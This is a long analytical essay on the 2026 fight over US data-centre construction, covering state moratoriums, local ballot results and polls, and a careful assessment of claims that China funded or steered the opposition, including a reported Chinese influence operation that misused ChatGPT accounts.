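A lawsuit against a state's pause would usually claim that it burdens interstate commerce, which would be a difficult case to make. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that imposed heavy costs on farmers in other states, partly because the law treated in-state and out-of-state producers alike. New York's order also treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike. Umatilla's petition avoids this difficulty because it relies on Oregon's own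 administrative law.

Support for uniform rules also comes from outside the industry. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund welcomed New York's order because rules that differ from town to town can shift development from one place to another. People can cite this variation to argue either for strict minimum standards or for limits on how strict local rules can be.

Some members of Congress want to strengthen local power. The Local Control Protection Act would keep decisions about data centres with communities, the opposite of what advocates of preemption want. The House has also passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them before then. The electricity vote is more significant because it shows where a House majority could agree, and members can support the bill while still arguing that America must beat China.

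### The votes of 3 November 2026

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states in the November elections. Most were proposals to restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

That lopsided result comes from voters who weren't a representative sample of the country. Measures reach the ballot where opponents have organised or a council already has doubts, so the 41 places were more likely than most to vote against data centres. They also make up about one in a thousand of the country's counties, municipalities and townships.

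The results are even weaker evidence of what voters think of China. Each measure covered one place, and a voter who wants America to win the race can still expect the project to go to another state. The votes do show that the argument, where anyone made it, wasn't enough to make people accept local drawbacks for a national benefit.

Advocates of preemption can also use this result. They can argue that if local voters nearly always refuse data centres when asked, leaving the decision to voters means losing the sites. But some places want data centres. Umatilla is suing to get its own, and the country needs only enough willing towns.

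### What the polls measure

Nearly three quarters of Americans, including more than 60% of Republicans, oppose building data centres in their own area, according to a Gallup poll published in May 2026. Inside Climate News, which cites the poll, does not give the exact question or the sample size. In Oregon, nearly two thirds of likely voters favoured a temporary ban in a poll commissioned by OPB. State polls typically have 500 to 1,000 respondents, which gives a margin of error of three or four points, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain a majority of that size.

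The two results measure different things. Someone who accepts the race-to-build argument could oppose a data centre nearby and still want many more built elsewhere. Support for a statewide ban is harder to reconcile with the argument, though developers could still build in other states, such as Texas. Neither poll included a question on whether people would accept a national halt if China kept building.

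Neither result isolates the effect of the China message. A pollster could measure it by randomly dividing respondents into two groups, telling only one that a pause would help China, and then asking both the same question about a moratorium. The difference between the groups' answers would be the effect of the message. A third group could hear about jobs and tax revenue, which would show whether the China message adds anything to the economic case.

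Such an experiment needs a larger sample than an ordinary poll. Suppose that 65% of people support a pause and the message cuts this to 60%. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, so the pollster could easily miss the effect. Each group would need nearly 1,500 people to give the pollster an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level.

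Respondents' reactions to reading a message once would also be weak evidence of its effect in a real campaign, where opponents reply. Respondents who hear that a pause helps China might think differently after hearing that the project would probably move to Ohio.

Without a test like this, the best clue is the messages the industry's own campaigners choose, and these differ. The American Edge Project warns about China, while Meta's small-town advertisements promised jobs. Companies that spend millions on advertising usually test it first, so Meta may have found that warnings about China persuade few people who live near a site. The American Edge Project has a different audience, since much of its advertising is about federal and state regulation.

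### Why it worked in Washington and not in the states

The race-to-build argument has had the most success with federal agencies, which now have orders to open land and shorten reviews. In Congress, it has mainly helped opponents of a national moratorium, including Warner, Fetterman and Gottheimer. The moratorium has little chance of passing, but those who want to override state and local limits have not managed to pass a law using the same argument.

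One explanation is that the race-to-build argument works better against a national moratorium, because the capacity premise is strongest there. On this view, Congress and Oregon's governor were both right, even though the governor worried less about China.

Another explanation is that data centres benefit the whole country but burden the people who would live beside them. Town councillors have to face those people at their next meeting, and most senators don't. This would produce the same pattern even if the argument had the same merit at every level of government.

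The federal government might also have adopted the same policy without the rivalry with China. The companies wanted faster permits, unions wanted work, and the Trump administration wanted more gas and coal. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would have struggled in a Republican Congress even if nobody had mentioned China. Biden's order is the best evidence that the rivalry itself influenced policy, because he had fewer of these other motives.

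Rising electricity bills and upcoming elections explain much of what the states did. Hochul and Kotek both began by leaving the issue to local governments and ended up with statewide pauses, in a year when both were running for re-election. Both major candidates for governor of Oregon supported a moratorium, so voters worried about China had no major candidate who opposed one. Texas, under a Republican governor, acted too, because requests for power had far exceeded its grid's capacity.

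We can't tell how many limits the argument prevented, because a decision not to impose one leaves no order to count. Some governors may have decided against a pause after hearing that it would help China, and legislators in some of the 13 states where bills stalled may have agreed. But there is no reported case in New York, Oregon or the November ballots of the China argument changing the decision of a governor, council or group of voters who had already concluded that the local burdens were too great.

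## The claim that opposition to data centres serves Beijing

In spring 2026, some advocates of construction went beyond warning that limits would help China and said China was behind the opposition. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor in a vast data centre planned for Utah, said in May that accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party were driving the backlash against it. Halper's *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration* reports that Interior Secretary Burgum said the next day that any place trying to build was "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda". Trump later said of the backlash that "a big part of it is China".

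People who make this charge often run together four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Limits on data centres benefit China | An estimate of how much compute the United States loses |
| Chinese state media promote criticism of American data centres | The articles and videos |
| Chinese-linked money reaches American campaign groups | Payment records, and signs that the money pays for work on data centres |
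| That money or publicity causes the opposition | Signs that people would otherwise have accepted the projects, such as weaker opposition where the campaigns didn't reach |

The claim that opposition to data centres benefits Beijing repeats the race-to-build argument and depends on the same capacity premise. A benefit to Beijing also wouldn't show why people oppose data centres. The chip sales that Washington approved would have helped China too, but that doesn't show that the Commerce Department was acting for Beijing.

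### The Lyman report

Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes cryptocurrency, set out the fullest version of the charge in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on 18 May 2026. He describes three strands of foreign influence and calls Sanders's April panel with two Chinese researchers their "culmination".

Part of the claim concerns state media. In October 2025 the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for rising American energy prices, and China Daily and the Global Times ran similar articles the following spring. Lyman points out that the Chinese government meanwhile pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres. This suggests that Beijing's outlets don't object to data centres as such. The report also covers the Russian outlet RT.

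Another strand of the claim concerns a network of American nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai. Singham moved about $278 million into six of them between 2017 and 2023. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that the network's output closely followed Chinese government positions. It also found that groups in the network had supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war organisation co-founded by Singham's wife, Jodie Evans. In January 2026 CodePink published an article opposing two Meta data centres.

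The last part of the claim concerns more than $2 billion that six foreign-linked charitable funds gave to American advocacy groups. The main donors Lyman names are the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, which a British billionaire founded. Some of the recipients were among the more than 230 organisations that signed a letter in December 2025 demanding a national moratorium.

Lyman worked from public documents, including tax filings, lists of grants, the outlets' own articles and earlier investigations. These can show who paid whom and who published what, but not that anybody followed instructions or changed a voter's mind. Lyman leaves the question of formal coordination to law enforcement and the intelligence agencies.

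The report draws some inferences that its documents don't support. It treats the 107 days between the letter and the moratorium bill as a sign of coordination, although Sanders had already called for a moratorium in December. Its conclusion also describes payments by Singham in India as "judicially identified" as Chinese government money, but the source is a police chargesheet, which is an accusation and not a court's finding.

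### Which of the money is Chinese

The $2 billion is European money. Masley, a blogger who disagrees with the opponents of data centres, checked each part of the claim in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* and found that the sum was mostly a decade of grants to hundreds of groups working on climate, health, conservation and other causes. Much of it predates the AI building boom. Lyman's link between the Oak Foundation and China consists of grants to make China's overseas infrastructure programme less polluting, including one of $1 million in 2018, which is an ordinary grant for a climate funder to make.

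A narrower count by the American Energy Institute, which promotes fossil fuels, found that 12 groups opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. That is about 2% of the $2 billion, and it still includes money for the groups' other work. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*, Wyss gave nearly $14 million to four groups that signed the letter, more than half of it to the Indivisible Project. These are substantial gifts to organisations that now oppose data centres, and it is fair to report on them, but they have no evident connection with Beijing.

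Singham's network is the only part of the claim that involves money with a plausible Chinese link reaching American groups, but nobody has publicly traced that money to the Chinese government. Singham reportedly sold the software company Thoughtworks for $785 million in 2017, so he may have been able to fund the gifts himself. Much of the network's material that Lyman cites attacks American chip export controls, and the network's articles on data centres date from mid-2025 or later, when local opposition was already widespread. Masley found only two loose ties to the network among the letter's 231 signatories.

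The moratorium bill is also an odd goal for Beijing, because it would add to the export controls that Chinese state media and Singham's network campaign against.

### The campaigns on the ground

Lyman's second report, published in June, is better evidence because it covers particular disputes, namely 21 campaigns in 14 states in which the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small American party, took part. Some of the party's leaders also lead Singham's nonprofits, though the report doesn't show that Singham funds the party. Lyman credits these campaigns with ten local moratoriums, a permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects.

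The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op* puts the investment they stopped, delayed or reduced at $23.6 billion. That total covers five projects, and a $12 billion campus in DeForest, Wisconsin, accounts for about half of it. Masley reports that a residents' group led the opposition there and the party supported it. Another $3.6 billion is for a project that Tucson, Arizona, rejected but that is going ahead on county land outside the city.

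The strongest case of the party's influence is Prince George's County, Maryland, where it led the campaign, trained residents to canvass and gathered 20,000 signatures before the county paused permits. A small organised group can evidently matter in one county. But even if the party had caused all eleven moratoriums and bans that Lyman counts, they would make up less than 4% of the 300 or more that local governments had adopted by the end of June.

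### Covert accounts and how many people saw them

There is good evidence that people in China secretly tried to join the debate. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. Their users wrote prompts in Chinese, asked for comments in English and posed as Americans. They also had ChatGPT make comic strips about families paying for data centres through their electricity bills, and fake accounts posted the strips on X. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI found no sign that the posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts.

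On 27 August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200, or about one in a thousand, posted about American AI and energy policy (Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026)). X didn't disclose how many people had seen the posts.

Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, searched stored data from suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Linvill said "no real humans saw these posts". He searched for only one hashtag, so he may have missed other posts from the 200 accounts. He also recognised some of the posts from OpenAI's report, so the two announcements probably describe the same operation.

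Other foreign activity is easy to find but mostly open or not Chinese. *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), by Alethea, a company that monitors online threats for clients, counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media from January to June. About 46 Chinese articles, fewer than two a week, contrasted China's success with American failure. The most deceptive work was Russian. One operation used a fake copy of the TechCrunch website to publish a story predicting an earthquake near a data centre in Armenia. Alethea also found that people in Bangladesh were running Facebook groups with names such as "Life in Oklahoma", perhaps for advertising money. It concluded that foreign governments had not created the grievance over data centres.

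In 2022 a Chinese network used fake accounts to attack a rare earths plant planned for Texas, so a similar campaign against data centres is quite plausible. But the researcher Renée DiResta stresses in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that evidence of such an effort doesn't show that it had an impact. DiResta helped analyse six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 midterms. Of their 705,864 posts, 84% got no likes.

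A better-hidden campaign could exist. Linvill said he couldn't rule out secret Chinese payments to influencers, but he saw no need for them when so many real people were already complaining (NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*).

### What Congress has asked for

On 4 June three Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI director and the president's science advisers for a briefing. Gizmodo reported that their letter refers to "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns". According to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, the evidence consisted of funding relationships, similar messages and what the lawmakers saw as ideological alignment. They relied mainly on Lyman's first report and one by Power the Future, an energy advocacy group whose main complaint is that environmental organisations are using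 data centres to elect Democrats. TechNet, a technology industry association, welcomed the lawmakers' request.

Six days later, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator from Arkansas, asked the Justice Department to investigate a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party". The letter cites the $2 billion without mentioning that the donors are European. It also presents the Indian police accusation against Singham's network as something that "various investigations have found". The letter states Lyman's claims more firmly than the think tank's report did, though no new evidence had appeared in between.

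Republicans wrote to the acting attorney general again in July to request an investigation (Mizell, 2026, *Blanche urged to investigate alleged foreign influence in fight against data centers*). In September two House committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the tax authorities to examine nonprofits linked to China (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). There is a reasonable case for an investigation, since it could find bank records or instructions that outsiders can't see. But a request to investigate doesn't show that the allegation is true, and Lyman had himself cited earlier House inquiries as evidence.

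### The replies, and the local causes

The Wyss Foundation told the Washington Post that it "does not provide funding to block or oppose data centers" and blamed "big crypto special interests" for the reports. CodePink called the claim that it speaks for the Chinese government "false and defamatory" and said data centres weren't a main focus of its work.

O'Leary made the most specific accusation, that two Utah organisations were "cells" working for China. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in earlier years. Gabi Finlayson of the other organisation, the consultancy Elevate Strategies, said nobody paid it to make content, "let alone any foreign government". On 25 June O'Leary said he had "no evidence" that China funded either organisation or the people he had named. Most of those he accused sued him for defamation.

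Local opponents also give reasons that can be explained without foreign influence. Kyle Schmidt, who has voted for Trump three times, organised neighbours against a Google data centre outside Tulsa, Oklahoma. They are paying for a lawsuit mainly with small donations raised by knocking on doors and holding a barbecue. Their only large donor is the Oklahoma Farm Bureau, which gave $15,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Republicans were only about 12 points less likely than Democrats to oppose data centre construction in Gallup's polling. A socialist party and a few European climate funders are unlikely to have persuaded most Republicans. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, said he had acted after listening to constituents and that "none of that has anything to do with China".

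Homegrown opposition can still be well organised. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, back a coalition of 500 groups that opposes unchecked construction. National groups supply towns with model laws and campaign guides, which probably helps moratoriums spread.

Technology industry groups that blame China admit that they can't say precisely how many of the posts come from there (Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026)). Lyman accepts that "Americans do have serious concerns". To show that foreign influence added much to those concerns, researchers would have to compare similar towns with and without the campaigns, or show that opinion moved after people saw the material, and Lyman's first report does neither.

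### When the source of an argument matters

The fake accounts that OpenAI found posted links to genuine news stories about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available. PJM, which runs the grid in Maryland and Virginia, held an auction that reached its price cap. Whether data centres drove up that price depends on supply and demand on PJM's grid, even if a Chinese contractor raises the question.

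The source does matter when people have to take something on trust. A post by a woman in Maryland saying that her electricity bill has doubled is some evidence about bills, but not if the writer is really a contractor in China. Fake accounts also make an opinion look more common than it is, which can mislead a councillor trying to judge what residents want. A funder can also pay for true statements about water use that leave out the tax revenue, and readers who know who is paying can look for what is missing.

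Foreign funding for political work is a fair subject for disclosure, especially when the donor directs the work or uses local people to hide its role. The Foreign Agents Registration Act already requires people who do political work under a foreign principal's direction to register. A grant or a shared opinion doesn't by itself trigger that requirement. Lyman wants Congress to also make nonprofits disclose foreign money they spend on policy advocacy. That rule could be reasonable if it covered large gifts, required nonprofits to state what each gift was for, and applied to every cause. Residents would learn very little from a bare total like the $2 billion about who was paying for a campaign in their town.

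The same test should apply to industry campaigns for construction, such as those of Meta and the American Edge Project. Meta paid for its small-town advertisements to promote data centres, while nobody has shown that most of the European grants were meant to fund opposition to them. But this doesn't show that supporters in places like Umatilla speak for the industry, since they have their own reasons to want the tax revenue.

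The people investigating foreign influence have interests as well. Lyman used to be public policy director at Riot Platforms, which builds infrastructure for digital assets and AI. OpenAI needs data centres, and so do the companies of Elon Musk, who owns X. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, advised taking such research "with a pinch of salt". OpenAI's finding that the posts had little reach is more credible because evidence of a large Chinese campaign would have suited the company better.

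Lyman also recommends that local officials find out who funds the organisations trying to influence their decisions on data centres. A council could do this by asking every group that testifies, for or against, to name its largest donors. It could also refuse to sign the kind of non-disclosure agreement that Amazon obtained from local governments in eastern Oregon.
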